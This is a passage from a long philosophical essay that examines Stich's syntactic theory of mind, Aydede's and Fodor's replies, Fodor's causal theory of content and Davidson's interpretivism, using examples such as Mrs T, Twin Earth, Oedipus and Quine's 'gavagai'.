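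The main reply accepts both premises but states psychological laws over narrow content, which duplicates share, so the laws satisfy the autonomy principle. Stich had already considered a version of this reply in 1978, on which an ordinary belief combines an inner belief with a relation to the world, much as knowledge combines belief with truth. He agreed that there must be some inner component but doubted that it was a belief. What he and his duplicate share does not determine a truth value or a reference, so he thought it represented nothing. Fodor later made the reply more precise by treating narrow content as a function from contexts to truth conditions. For the state that the two Oscars share, the function gives a condition about H₂O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. If this works, the shared state does represent something once the context is given, and the autonomy argument counts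 only against wide content.

By 1991 Stich granted, at least for the sake of argument, that narrow content could pass the duplicate test. He suggested a way to express it: "believes that [water is wet]", with brackets, applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their duplicates. He objected that narrow content inherits the vagueness of everyday content and sorts states too coarsely. To show that it is too coarse, he distinguished two standards for sameness of syntax. Two states have the same "skinny" syntax if they interact with other internal states in much the same ways. States with the same "fat" syntax must also have similar causal links with stimuli and behaviour. Stich says he had always meant fat syntax.

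Stich's example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If a trusted informant told Keller and Stich that there was a fat cat in the room, both would believe it, and their beliefs would have the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds would cause Stich, and not Keller, to form this belief, so the two states differ in fat syntax. Stich argues that if mental processes respond only to syntax, accurate laws will have to distinguish states that have the same narrow content.

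### What Stich hopes to gain

When people ascribe beliefs in everyday life, they compare them by causal pattern, surrounding beliefs and reference, and which of these matters most depends on the context. Stich compares beliefs only by causal pattern, so he expects his laws to cover people whose beliefs can't be described well in the psychologist's language.

Stich's main example is Mrs T. He imagines telling her, late in her illness, that if McKinley was assassinated then he is buried in Ohio, and she replies that in that case he is buried in Ohio. The syntactic law covers this whether or not she still counts as believing that McKinley was assassinated. She has a B-state with the formula F, acquires one with F→G, and ends up with one with G. Because her remaining states keep their causal powers, the law applies to her before and throughout her illness, and nobody has to decide when she stopped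 having the belief.

The theory treats the boy who says that E = mc² without knowing any physics in the same way. His state may combine with others by the same rules as a physicist's state, even though he has few others for it to combine with. A psychologist who studies the Nuer doesn't have to find an English sentence for what they believe about the sacrificial cucumber, because a formula with the right place in the laws is enough. The theory also covers someone whose use of a name has such a complicated history that nobody can say whom it refers to.

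Stich concedes that the same laws will not cover people whose perception or reasoning works differently, but he thinks a theorist can always introduce new formulas and write new laws for them. He believes a content psychologist could not do the same, for lack of sentences that describe what such people think.

### Aydede's parity argument

Aydede aims to remove Stich's reason for preferring syntax. He argues that if content has the faults Stich describes, syntactic types have them too. He does not accept that content has those faults, but his argument does not show that it lacks them.

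He first asks which laws give a state its type. Stich's examples are all logical laws like the one above, which apply to any formula of a given shape. Such laws cannot distinguish one simple formula from another. Suppose a theorist pairs one of Mrs T's states with "McKinley was assassinated" and another with "snow is white", then swaps the two formulas everywhere, including inside longer formulas. Every logical law remains true, because none of them mentions either formula. Aydede makes this point by noting that, given the right conditional, a person can infer any formula from any other, so all formulas have the same potential logical connections.

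The theory therefore needs laws about particular symbols. For example, someone who acquires a B-state with the formula "x is a cow" will typically acquire one with the formula "x is an animal", where the English words are only labels. Such a law might hold because the person also has a B-state for "all cows are animals" and applies the logical law to it. In that case, the type of her state depends on which other B-states she has, and Stich objected to this kind of dependence in content. Or she might have a special rule that takes her directly from one symbol to the other, in which case only people who have the rule can have a state of that type.

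Neither option helps with Mrs T. One of the laws that would identify her state leads from "someone is assassinated" to "someone is dead", but when someone asked her whether McKinley was dead, she didn't know. Stich would say that her state is identified by its potential to interact with other states, not by its actual interactions. Aydede answers that she has lost this potential. If someone taught her that assassinated people are dead, she could draw the conclusion again, but only by a logical law that applies equally well to any other formula. Like the content psychologist, the syntactic theorist can't say which state she is in.

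Aydede denies that links with stimuli and behaviour provide what is missing. He argues that most beliefs have no characteristic stimulus, because what a person comes to believe on seeing something depends on what she already believes. He quotes Fodor's remark that almost anything might bring "horse" to the mind of a properly informed observer. Stich had made the same point in 1983 against philosophers who define content by causal role. He wrote that no particular sensation typically causes the belief that the economy is in bad shape, and that his own belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta does not cause him to do much.

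The proposal therefore depends mostly on laws about particular symbols, and Aydede doubts that there are enough good ones. They would have to hold across people, be more than accidental regularities, and give each formula a unique role. The law from "bachelor" to "unmarried" probably holds for everyone who has the concept of a bachelor, but few laws are like this. In an example Aydede takes from the philosopher Ned Block, cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies. Without the words, these two facts have the same structure, so they don't help to tell cat-thoughts from dog-thoughts. A theorist could add widely shared opinions, such as the belief that stars are celestial objects, but these vary between societies. The ancient Greeks apparently thought the stars were holes in the celestial spheres. Adding enough opinions to make every role unique may produce roles that only one person's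 states can fill.

The philosopher Brian Loar had proposed a theory of content with the same structure as Stich's theory, but with propositions in place of formulas. If narrow causal role is too unstable to determine a state's content on Loar's theory, it is also too unstable to determine the state's formula on Stich's. Aydede finds it puzzling that Stich gave up content because he found it holistic and replaced it with causal role, when Fodor refused to define content by causal role because he thought this led to holism.

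### Why a looser standard does not produce types

Stich does not require two states to have exactly the same causal role, so he could say that a near match is enough. A small example shows the problem with this. Suppose there are ten causal links a state can have, and three agents have similar states. A's state has all ten links, B's lacks one, and C's lacks that one and another. Two states agree on a link if both have it or both lack it, and they count as the same type if they agree on at least nine links.

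| Pair | Links on which they agree | Same type? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | Yes |
| B and C | 9 | Yes |
| A and C | 8 | No |

A's state is the same type as B's, and B's is the same type as C's, but A's is not the same type as C's. This cannot be right, because two states that are each the same type as a third must be the same type as each other. Otherwise, a law about that type would have no definite set of states to apply to.

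Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 7.5, the states of A, B and C all match. But a fourth agent, D, could have a state that lacks the same two links as C's and one more. D's state would then match B's and C's but not A's, because it agrees with A's on only seven links. Requiring agreement on all ten links avoids the inconsistency, but it puts each of the four agents in a separate type.

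A better option is to compare every state with a single list of laws, as Stich's 1983 wording suggests. If the list consists of A's ten links and a state must have at least nine of them, A's and B's states belong to the type and C's does not. This is consistent, but the theorist has to choose the list. If the theorist started from C's eight links instead, all three states would have every link on the list. Whether C's state belongs to the type therefore depends on whose links the theorist starts with, which is the parochialism that Stich wanted to avoid.

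Counting links also gives them equal weight, though some matter more than others. Aydede points out that the symbols for "gay" and "lesbian" may have very similar causal roles, differing in just a few links, such as those to "male homosexual" and "female homosexual". A loose standard of similarity could put them in the same type.

### Replies on Stich's behalf

Stich accepted in 1983 that his theory involves a kind of holism. No state can count as having a formula unless many other states do too, because the laws define them all together. But he held that this differs from the holism of everyday belief, since a state's formula depends on what the state would do, regardless of which other states the person is in. This is a fair answer for logical laws, but it fails for laws about particular symbols if people obey those laws only because of what else they believe. Aydede argues that the theory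 needs such laws.

Fat syntax helps somewhat, because links with stimuli and behaviour make each state's role more distinctive. But two people are then less likely to have states of the same type. Judging by the Helen Keller example, which Stich used against Fodor, a deaf and blind woman and a man who can see and hear have different types of state when they both believe that there is a fat cat in the room. Stich adds that people who differ enough in how well they reason have states that differ even in skinny syntax. He had expected his theory to cover such people better than a psychology of content could. He might answer that accurate laws are this fine-grained, but then he has little ground to object that laws over content exclude unusual minds.

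A defender of Stich's proposal could also write separate laws for each group. Aydede responds that content psychologists can do this too, and that anthropologists already do when they describe how the beliefs of an unfamiliar culture fit together.

Stich's best option may be to give up part of the original claim. To apply the logical law to Mrs T, a theorist needs to know only that one of her states has an arrow formula and that another has the formula before the arrow. He doesn't need to know that her state has the same formula as anyone else's, or as the state she had at forty. The theory allows this because each person has her own pairing of states with formulas. In this weaker form, the law still covers Mrs T, the child and the Nuer. But laws about particular beliefs no longer carry over between people, and causal role can't show that Mrs T still has the state she started with. A neuroscientist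 might follow one physical state through her illness, but would be identifying it by its make-up and history.

Content psychologists can weaken their laws in a similar way. Aydede suggests that they can generalise over the contents of people's states without putting them into words, as long as there is a fact about when two contents are the same. Stich doubted that there was such a fact, so this does not settle their disagreement. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich later agreed with the philosopher Frances Egan that his own position on whether scientific psychology needs content was "less than clear".

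### Syntax without semantics

In his 1990 paper "The Language of Thought: No Syntax Without Semantics", Tim Crane questioned whether anything can have syntax without having meaning. Physical shape alone does not give a mark a syntax. To call a mark a name, a predicate or a connective is to say what it contributes to meaningful sentences. If so, nobody can describe a brain state's syntax without relying on what the state means.

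An electronic circuit illustrates the difficulty. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if a low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The causal facts don't determine which of the two it computes.

Stich can accept this, because he doesn't need to call anything "and" or "or". He only needs a formal rule that matches what the circuit does, and a table of high and low voltages is one. The argument is a bigger problem for Fodor, who wants mental sentences to have a logical form in the full sense, than for someone who uses formulas only as indices.

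Aydede gives a more practical version of the argument, about how a psychologist could build a syntactic theory. The psychologist starts out knowing nothing about the causal network inside her subjects. She cannot refer to "the B-state with the formula F", because that phrase picks out a state only once the theory is more or less complete. She has to begin with descriptions such as "the belief that it is raining". Loar did this. He stated his laws over propositions and replaced the propositions with formal expressions at the end.

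One might reply that it doesn't matter how a scientist arrives at a theory. Aydede answers that sorting states by content at the start would bring in all the vagueness and parochialism that Stich complained of. This answer seems too strong, since a science can correct its first sorting later, as physics did with heat. Aydede also argues that a successful theory of this kind would partly explain what gives states their content. If he is right, the theory would not show that content is unscientific, although its finished laws may still leave content out.

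His argument applies to brains better than to artificial neural networks. With a language model, a researcher can refer to any pattern of activations by listing its numbers, then change it and record what happens. The method behind Anthropic's "spider" direction does not depend on what the word means either, since one can identify a token by its spelling. But this solves the problem only within a single network, because the same numbers pick out nothing comparable in a network with different weights. It also does not show that the patterns correspond to formulas. In 1991 Stich himself said that his syntactic account would not fit comfortably with connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Language models are networks of this kind.

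## Fodor's defence of laws stated over content

Fodor accepted much of what Stich says about what happens inside the head. In "Methodological Solipsism" (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, he describes the mind as a kind of computer that rearranges symbols without regard to what they mean. But he also held that psychology has laws stated in terms of what people's thoughts mean, and he spent much of the next fifteen years explaining how both could be true.

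### The formality condition

Fodor holds that someone who thinks that Marvin is melancholy and someone who hopes so stand in different relations to the same inner representation, whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. His stronger claim, the formality condition, is that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. An operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property. Fodor admits that this is not very clear, because nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, so he relies on the metaphor that formal operations respond to the shapes of symbols.

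One of Fodor's illustrations is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that arranged simulated blocks on request and discussed them more or less in English. Its memory contained whatever it would have contained if there had been real blocks to perceive and move. In Fodor's words, "all its beliefs are false", but this made no difference to anything the program did. Similarly, he thinks human mental processes work on whatever the senses put into memory, and would work the same way if the senses were wrong. The formality condition therefore excludes knowledge from psychology, as Stich's autonomy principle did. It also excludes sight, since people can see only what is there.

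Stich's conclusion seems to follow, because if only the form of a state affects what happens next, then laws about what happens next need to mention only form. Stich asked in 1983 how Fodor could accept the formality condition and still believe in laws over content. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, thinks this is a good question and notes that almost nobody else had asked it. Stich also thought working psychologists were already on his side because, as he read it, the cognitive psychology of the 1970s and early 1980s did not mention content in its generalisations.

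In 1980 Fodor answered that content and form nearly always go together. Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, we can predict that he will call on his neighbour. But if he believes that the girl he wants to meet is in Latvia, he won't. To explain what John does, we need to know how he represents her. Fodor proposed that representations with different contents of this kind also differ in form, so a psychologist who sorts thoughts by content will also be sorting them by form, "plus or minus a bit". He knew of exceptions, such as when Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". They may think it in the same words, yet Sam's thought can be true while Misha's is false. Fodor recommended keeping both ways of sorting.

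This left Stich's question unanswered, and Fodor still needed a reason for psychologists to mention content at all. When content and form coincide, a law stated over form explains the same behaviour as a law stated over content. When they diverge, as with Sam and Misha, Fodor himself used form to explain why the two men behave alike.

### Laws and the mechanisms that implement them

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argues that Stich has missed the distinction between a law and the mechanism that makes it hold. For example, it is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children. Geneticists can explain why in terms of genes, without mentioning the property of being tall, but the law is still about height. Fodor holds that the laws of psychology are likewise intentional, even though computational mechanisms implement them.

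Two adding machines illustrate what "implement" means here. One is electronic and stores each number in four switches, so that 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. To add 7 and 5, its circuits combine the switches column by column and leave them at 1100, which stands for 12. The other machine has a units wheel and a tens wheel, each marked with the digits 0 to 9. Entering 7 turns the units wheel seven places, and entering 5 turns it five more, past 9 to 2. As it passes 9, it moves the tens wheel to 1, so the wheels read 12.

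Voltages drive one adding machine and gear teeth drive the other, so neither mechanism responds to numbers. But because each setting of the switches or wheels stands for a number, one law covers both machines: if someone enters two numbers, the machine shows their sum. An engineer who knew only about the voltages and the teeth could predict every setting but could not say what the machines have in common.

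Devitt warns that it is easy to appeal to levels in this way, because defenders of a folk opinion that scientists found no use for could call it true at a different level. He therefore sets two conditions. The higher-level theory must explain something that the lower-level theory does not, and the things it mentions must either reduce to lower-level things, as water reduces to H₂O, or be implemented by them. Devitt argues that Fodor's laws meet neither condition.

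Laws stated over wide content are the hardest to implement. Putnam's two Oscars perform the same computations on their "water" symbols although the symbols refer to different liquids, so the computations alone do not determine which liquid a law is about. In his 1987 book, Fodor avoided this problem by stating his laws over narrow content. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) point out in *Staving Off Catastrophe* that this fits badly with his stipulation, in the same book, that a science supports everyday psychology only if its states can be true or false. A narrow content is neither until somebody specifies a context.

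By the time of *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor had decided that psychology could do without narrow content. Aydede notes that the title of one chapter is Stich's puzzle about how psychological laws can be intentional if cognition is computational. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe the book as an attempt to reconcile the computational model with the view that content consists only of causal or lawful relations between brain states and the world. Fodor answers that a law needs content and computation to go together reliably, but not in every conceivable world. There is no XYZ, so anybody who has the relevant computational state is in fact thinking about H₂O. This standard seems reasonable, since geneticists do not have to show that genes for tallness would produce tall people in a famine.

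### The pedestrian at the telephone

Fodor still has to name something that laws over content explain but laws over syntax do not. The best-known example comes from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian sees a car skid and crash. He looks inside the car, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1. We predict this by supposing that he believes somebody is hurt and that he wants to get help.

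He could have come to believe this in many other ways. He might have heard the crash from indoors, or a child might have told him about it. Different light and sound would have reached him and caused different events in his nervous system. He could also have gone for help by another route, perhaps by stopping a police car. A physiologist would explain each combination separately and would miss the regularity that covers them all, which is that people who believe somebody is badly hurt tend to try to get help.

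In chapter 8 of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich replies that the example counts against laws stated in physiological terms, which his theory does not use. Syntactic types are abstract too, so all the routes to the belief can end in a B-state with the same formula, F. A single law can then connect that B-state, together with a suitable D-state, to the movements of dialling. A syntactic theorist would also have one law where the physiologist has many, without having to say that F has anything to do with accidents.

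This reply works well for a single pedestrian. To extend it to everyone, Stich has to assume that all people who believe there has been an accident are in states of the same syntactic type. Fodor doubted this. In an unpublished paper that Devitt quotes, he says that the states under one psychological law may differ greatly in their computational characteristics, because different computations can produce similar psychological effects. Suppose one witness stores the scene as something like a map and another as a list of sentences. Different rules govern what they can do with what they have stored, so their states differ in syntax, yet both phone for an ambulance. Stich needs a separate law for each of them, and another for each further kind of witness. Aydede's doubts about matching particular formulas across people suggest that such cases would be common.

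The actions differ too. A witness in London dials 999, one in Chicago dials 911, and a third shouts to a neighbour. No type of bodily movement covers all three. A follower of Stich could answer that "getting help" already describes behaviour by its aim, so only someone who has decided to use content will see a regularity. But anyone can check whether an ambulance arrives without assuming anything about what the witnesses believe. An observer who had only the syntactic laws would find it hard to explain why so many different movements have the same result.

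Pylyshyn's example therefore supports Fodor to the extent that people's internal workings vary, which neither Fodor nor Stich could check. If everyone stored information about accidents in the same format, Stich could match each of Fodor's laws with one of his own.

### What makes a symbol refer to horses

This helps Fodor only if he can answer Stich's charge of parochialism, which requires an account of content that does not depend on who is ascribing it. Fodor holds that a mental symbol refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. A child's symbol refers to horses because of how the child is connected with horses. A psychologist's beliefs may help her discover that connection, but they play no part in creating it.

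The simplest version, which Fodor calls the Crude Causal Theory, says that a symbol expresses a property if, as a matter of law, all and only the things with that property cause the symbol to occur. Let HORSE be the mental symbol for horses. Both "all" and "only" are too strong, since the horses of ancient Athens cause nobody to think HORSE now, and a cow on a dark evening can cause someone to think it. If a symbol refers to whatever causes it, HORSE refers to horses and to cows on dark evenings, so thinking HORSE on seeing such a cow is not a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives another example: if both dogs and blows to the head cause a symbol to occur, a causal theorist has to explain why it means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

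Fodor's solution is asymmetric dependence. Suppose that both As and Bs cause a symbol S. Then S refers to As, and its occurrences in response to Bs are errors, if two conditions hold:

1. If Bs did not cause S, As would still cause it.
2. If As did not cause S, Bs would not cause it either.

In the cow example, the Bs are cows and the As are horses. If the evening light were better, or the observer's eyesight sharper, so that cows never caused HORSE, horses would still cause it, so condition 1 holds. If horses did not cause HORSE, perhaps because the observer had never learned to use that symbol for them, a cow in the dark would not cause it either, since it did so only by looking like a horse. Condition 2 therefore holds as well, so HORSE refers to horses and the observer has made a mistake. If the symbol had meant "horse or cow", cows would still have caused it without the link to horses,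 and condition 2 would have failed.

Neither condition mentions meaning, belief or similarity to an ascriber. If the conditions pick out the right things, Fodor has a way to specify content without relying on any of these, which the critics of Stich lacked.

### Problems for the causal theory

Jones and colleagues think that the conditions pick out the wrong things when two kinds of object are hard to tell apart. Suppose Disney's special-effects department disguises a donkey so well that someone takes it for a horse even on careful inspection. That person has plainly made a mistake. But condition 1 requires that horses would still cause HORSE if disguised donkeys did not. Because the donkeys look just like horses, they would most likely stop causing HORSE only if something went badly wrong with the person's eyes or brain, and then horses would not cause it either. Condition 1 therefore fails,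 and the person's symbol means "horse or Disney donkey".

A defender of Fodor could break the link in a different way. Suppose Jones required a blood test before applying HORSE to anything. Jones would then stop applying it to donkeys but still apply it to horses. This gives the right answer, but the defender has to explain why this is the relevant change to imagine. The natural explanation is that Jones wants to apply the symbol only to horses, which assumes the content that the theory was meant to explain.

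Protons raise a different problem, because nobody can see one. Fodor describes a physicist who sees a red mark on a photographic plate and, because of her theory, thinks PROTON. Her theory consists of beliefs, and an account of content that relied on their contents would be circular. Fodor therefore treats whatever links the mark to the symbol PROTON as a black box. His account requires only that protons reliably cause PROTON through the traces they leave.

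Jones and colleagues reply with a story about an island whose inhabitants worship many gods. A working proton detector washes ashore, and its red light goes on whenever a proton strikes the detector. The chief priest announces that the light is a sign of the god Jaf. From then on, protons reliably cause the islanders to think JAF, so on Fodor's theory JAF appears to mean "proton", which seems absurd. Fodor might accept this result, since he says that people with crazy theories can still have the concept of a proton. But philosophers usually test a theory of content by checking whether it matches their intuitions about what people are thinking. If Fodor sets those intuitions aside, it is unclear what would show that his theory is right.

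Stich could also raise an objection that does not depend on the story's details. If philosophers accept or reject theories of reference by asking whether they themselves would say that the islanders are thinking about protons, then the account again depends on the habits of people who ascribe beliefs. Fodor could avoid this by judging the theory by whether the contents it assigns yield good psychological laws. But he would then need the laws first, and he had hoped that the theory of content would help to justify using them.

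In the 1980 paper, Fodor himself had doubted that anyone could produce a science of the relations between thoughts and their objects. To state a law connecting salt with thoughts of salt, a psychologist would need a description of salt that figures in scientific laws, such as "NaCl", which only chemists could supply. There may be no such description of pencils, because there are no laws about pencils as such. Asymmetric dependence requires less, because it is a general condition that does not require anyone to list the laws. But it still requires that pencils reliably cause PENCIL, and the 1980 paper gave reasons to doubt that a law connects them.

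These objections leave the causal theory without a convincing account of which causal relation matters. They don't show that Stich was right to make content depend on the ascriber, because some better account might succeed.

### Fodor's answer to holism

Mrs T seemed to lose her belief about McKinley when she lost the beliefs around it. If content depends on surrounding beliefs in this way, laws over content face a further difficulty. Fodor defines meaning holism as the doctrine that a belief's content depends on all of its "epistemic liaisons", the propositions that the believer takes to be relevant to its truth. Suppose two opera lovers think that Callas was a better singer than Tebaldi, but only one of them cares about Robert J. Lurtsema's opinion. If holism is true, they have different beliefs. Since hardly any two people agree about everything relevant to a question, hardly any two would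 share a belief, and laws over content would not generalise.

Fodor thinks the best argument for holism comes from functional-role semantics, the view that the causal relations among a person's thoughts help determine their content. He therefore looks for a theory of content on which they do not. According to the causal theory, a physicist's beliefs help connect protons with her symbol for them, but the symbol refers to protons because of that connection, whichever beliefs maintain it. Two physicists with very different theories can therefore both think about protons, and a psychologist can count them as having the same belief without deciding how much else they must agree on.

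He also argues that functional-role semantics has trouble with Twin Earth. The Oscars' thoughts have the same functional role, so on this theory they should express the same proposition, yet their truth depends on different liquids. Jones and colleagues find the objection odd because Fodor had already shown how to answer it, which is to say that a functional role could determine a narrow content instead of a complete proposition.

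Jones and colleagues also call Fodor's holist a straw man. They know of nobody who thinks that a single difference of opinion about Lurtsema changes what people believe about Callas. Stich had claimed only that beliefs differ in content when the beliefs around them differ substantially. On this view, believing that p is like being an echidna, in that neither has a sharp boundary. The ancestors of today's echidnas were less like echidnas the further back one goes, and biologists use the category even though no particular generation was the first.

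The comparison works best where there are clear gaps between kinds. Living echidnas are very different from all other living animals, so biologists rarely face doubtful cases. People's beliefs may differ only gradually, with no such gaps. If so, substantial similarity will fail to sort them into types, for the same reason that counting shared causal links failed for Stich's syntactic states. Jones and colleagues concede that graded content has its own problems, since it is unclear what a law about people who desire that Q implies for somebody whose desire is only "0.7 the desire that Q".

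Fodor's theory avoids treating sameness of content as a matter of degree, but it can conflict with ordinary judgment. Whether Mrs T's symbol for assassination still refers to assassinations depends on whether they can still cause it to occur. She could no longer recognise one, but a neighbour's report that a senator had been assassinated might still trigger the symbol. If that is enough, she still believes that McKinley was assassinated, though nearly everyone told Stich she did not, and Fodor would have a law over content that covers her when she runs to the red button. If it is not enough, she has lost the content because losing other beliefs broke the causal link. This would not make holism true, since only the beliefs that maintained the link would matter, but it would leave her outside the law, as Stich predicted.

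### One woman under two descriptions

Reference alone seems insufficient to explain what people do. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother. If the content of his desire is just to marry a certain woman, then wanting to marry Jocasta and wanting to marry his mother have the same content, and a law over content would predict the same behaviour from both. This is especially awkward for Fodor, who had used Oedipus in 1980 to argue that explanations of behaviour must take account of how the agent represents things.

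Fodor can say that Oedipus had two symbols, JOCASTA and MY MOTHER, which refer to the same woman but differ in form. This difference allows them to have different effects, so Oedipus courts her when he thinks of her as Jocasta and recoils when he thinks of her as his mother. But this explanation of his behaviour relies on the syntax of the symbols, and Stich could adopt it without mentioning that both refer to the same person.

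In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor treats such cases as exceptions. He argues that psychological laws hold only when other things are equal, and that most people usually know the identities that matter for their plans. If they didn't, they would seldom get what they wanted, and it would be a mystery why acting on beliefs and desires succeeds as often as it does. This is a good reason to think that such cases are not the rule, but they are hardly rare. People sometimes fail to recognise a colleague's voice on the telephone, for example. Everyday psychology also explains these cases very well. "He didn't know she was his mother" is a good explanation of why Oedipus married Jocasta, and a scientific psychology that treated his ignorance as an accident outside its laws would explain less than everyday psychology does.

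The alternative is to make content finer-grained than reference. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, distinguished what a name refers to from its sense, which is roughly the way it presents that thing. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. Segal (2009), in *Keep making sense*, argues for a notion of content close to Frege's and against Fodor's causal and referential one. If psychological laws were stated over senses, they could distinguish Oedipus's two desires by their content. But we would then need an account of what determines a sense, and an obvious candidate is the symbol's role in the person's thinking, which leads back towards holism.

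Elsewhere, Fodor added functional role to his account of belief as a separate element, alongside the person, the symbol and the propositional content. Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, argues that this forces a choice. If functional role helps to determine content, Fodor must give up the view that each symbol has its content independently of the others. If it only helps to determine what a symbol causes, he must amend the formality condition, under which the symbol's form determines its effects. Fodor's defence is weakest here, because the explanations that laws over content are supposed to preserve often depend on how people think of things.

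### One law and many mechanisms

Fodor's reply to Stich relies on mechanisms that differ from one person to the next, which raises the question of whether one law could hold across them. Other sciences suggest that it could. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that a cause in a higher-level science may not correspond to anything a lower-level science treats as a unit. For example, geneticists cite the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a cause, even though she thinks its chemical structure has no special importance for biochemists. The example is not ideal, because biochemists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but her point does not depend on it. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, compares the implementation of beliefs to the use of paper transactions to exchange money. Money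 does not require paper, and everyday talk of beliefs likewise requires only that some mechanism implements them.

In the early 1990s, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim questioned why very different mechanisms should obey the same law. His example was jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite give us no reason to expect the same results from nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. If the belief that someone is hurt is as mixed a category as jade, psychologists who study a hundred witnesses may learn nothing about the next one.

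The adding machines suggest an answer to Kim. They have little in common physically, but both give sums because their makers designed them to and would have discarded any that did not. Something similar may be true of people, since those who drew the wrong conclusions from an accident would have had many occasions to learn better. It may also be true of language models, since researchers have found that networks trained on the same task can solve it by different algorithms. One can expect a law over content to hold despite differences in mechanism where there is pressure towards the same result, and there was no such pressure in the case of jade.

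However, the law will hold only for the range of cases where that pressure has acted. If someone enters 9 and 8, the machine with wheels shows 17. The electronic machine shows 1, because 17 in binary is 10001 and the machine has only four switches, so it loses the leading 1. The law about sums correctly predicts what both machines do with small numbers, but an engineer has to look inside each machine to predict where it stops adding and what it will show instead.

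## Belief as what a good interpreter would ascribe

Fodor wanted to show that a thought has its content no matter who describes it. Stich thought that everyday content depends on the describer, and that science should therefore not use it. Interpretivists also hold that content depends on an interpreter, but they consider this part of what belief is. On their view, to believe that p is to be correctly interpretable as believing that p. They have to explain what makes an interpretation correct, and whether two conflicting interpretations can both be correct.

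### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", tries the word in other situations, and notes when people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, and the word might apply to those instead. Pointing won't settle the matter, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

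The linguist could point at the ears and then the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to show that the word means the whole animal. But to ask the question, she had to translate some local expression as "is the same as". A rival could translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", and the "yes" would then fit his theory that gavagais are rabbit parts. Quine thought that with enough adjustments of this kind, linguists could write complete translation manuals that disagree but fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He held that no further fact makes one manual right, and called this the indeterminacy of translation. The rabbit example supports only part of the claim, since both manuals make each whole sentence true in the same circumstances. Quine's argument that manuals could also disagree about whole sentences is more disputed.

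Quine took indeterminacy to show that there could be no science of belief, although he was happy to keep talking about beliefs in everyday life. He did not try to defend belief against the charge of parochialism, and on this question he is closer to Stich than to the interpretivists he influenced. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) describes his own theory of ascription as an elaboration of Quine's remark that we imagine ourselves in the speaker's state of mind and then say what comes naturally.

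### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson made Quine's linguist the basis of a theory of belief. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), his interpreter can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. The speaker holds it true partly because of its meaning and partly because of what he believes. If she knew either the meanings or his beliefs, she could work out the other, but she starts with neither.

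Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own lights. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise, she tentatively adopts this rule:

> "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at time t, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.

She then looks for rules about words and grammar that yield a statement of this kind for every sentence Kurt could say. Almost any rule would fit one sentence, but the same words recur in thousands of others, so later evidence can force her to start again.

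Davidson called the assumption the principle of charity. It allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain. Suppose a man sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. He probably mistook one boat for the other if he had a poor view, and probably uses the word differently from the interpreter if he saw it clearly. Either way, the interpreter leaves most of the man's beliefs about boats intact.

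Davidson thought interpreters have no choice about charity, because if a creature's beliefs seemed mostly false or inconsistent, we would have no reason to think it had any. He answered the charge of parochialism by saying that an interpreter has only her own standards to start from, but that this does no harm if different interpretations record the same facts. He compared these interpretations to temperature scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but the different numbers don't make temperature subjective.

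The comparison with temperature scales works where a rule converts one description into the other. Fahrenheit and Celsius have such a rule, F = 1.8C + 32, and so do descriptions in terms of rabbits and rabbit parts. No such rule exists for Mrs T, whom one person describes as believing that McKinley was assassinated and another as no longer believing it. Davidson could say that she is at the edge of what anyone can interpret, so we shouldn't expect a clear answer. But Stich's complaint was that psychology should cover such people.

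### Whether there could be a wholly untranslatable way of thinking

Stich also thought that there could be minds with perfectly serviceable beliefs that we could never describe. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argues that this makes no sense, at least if none of what they think can be translated:

1. A scheme of concepts wholly different from ours would be a language that we could not translate at all.
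2. To count as a scheme, it must either organise something, such as the world, or fit something, such as the evidence of the senses.
3. One can organise only what has parts, as one organises a closet by arranging the shirts and shoes in it. If a language organises things that we can also pick out, we can translate some of it.
4. For sentences to fit all the possible evidence is simply for them to be true.
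5. A wholly different scheme would therefore be a language that is largely true but untranslatable.
6. We have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation.
7. So we have no understanding of a wholly different scheme.

Davidson supports step 6 with a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski placed on definitions of truth. For example, an English definition of truth for German must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

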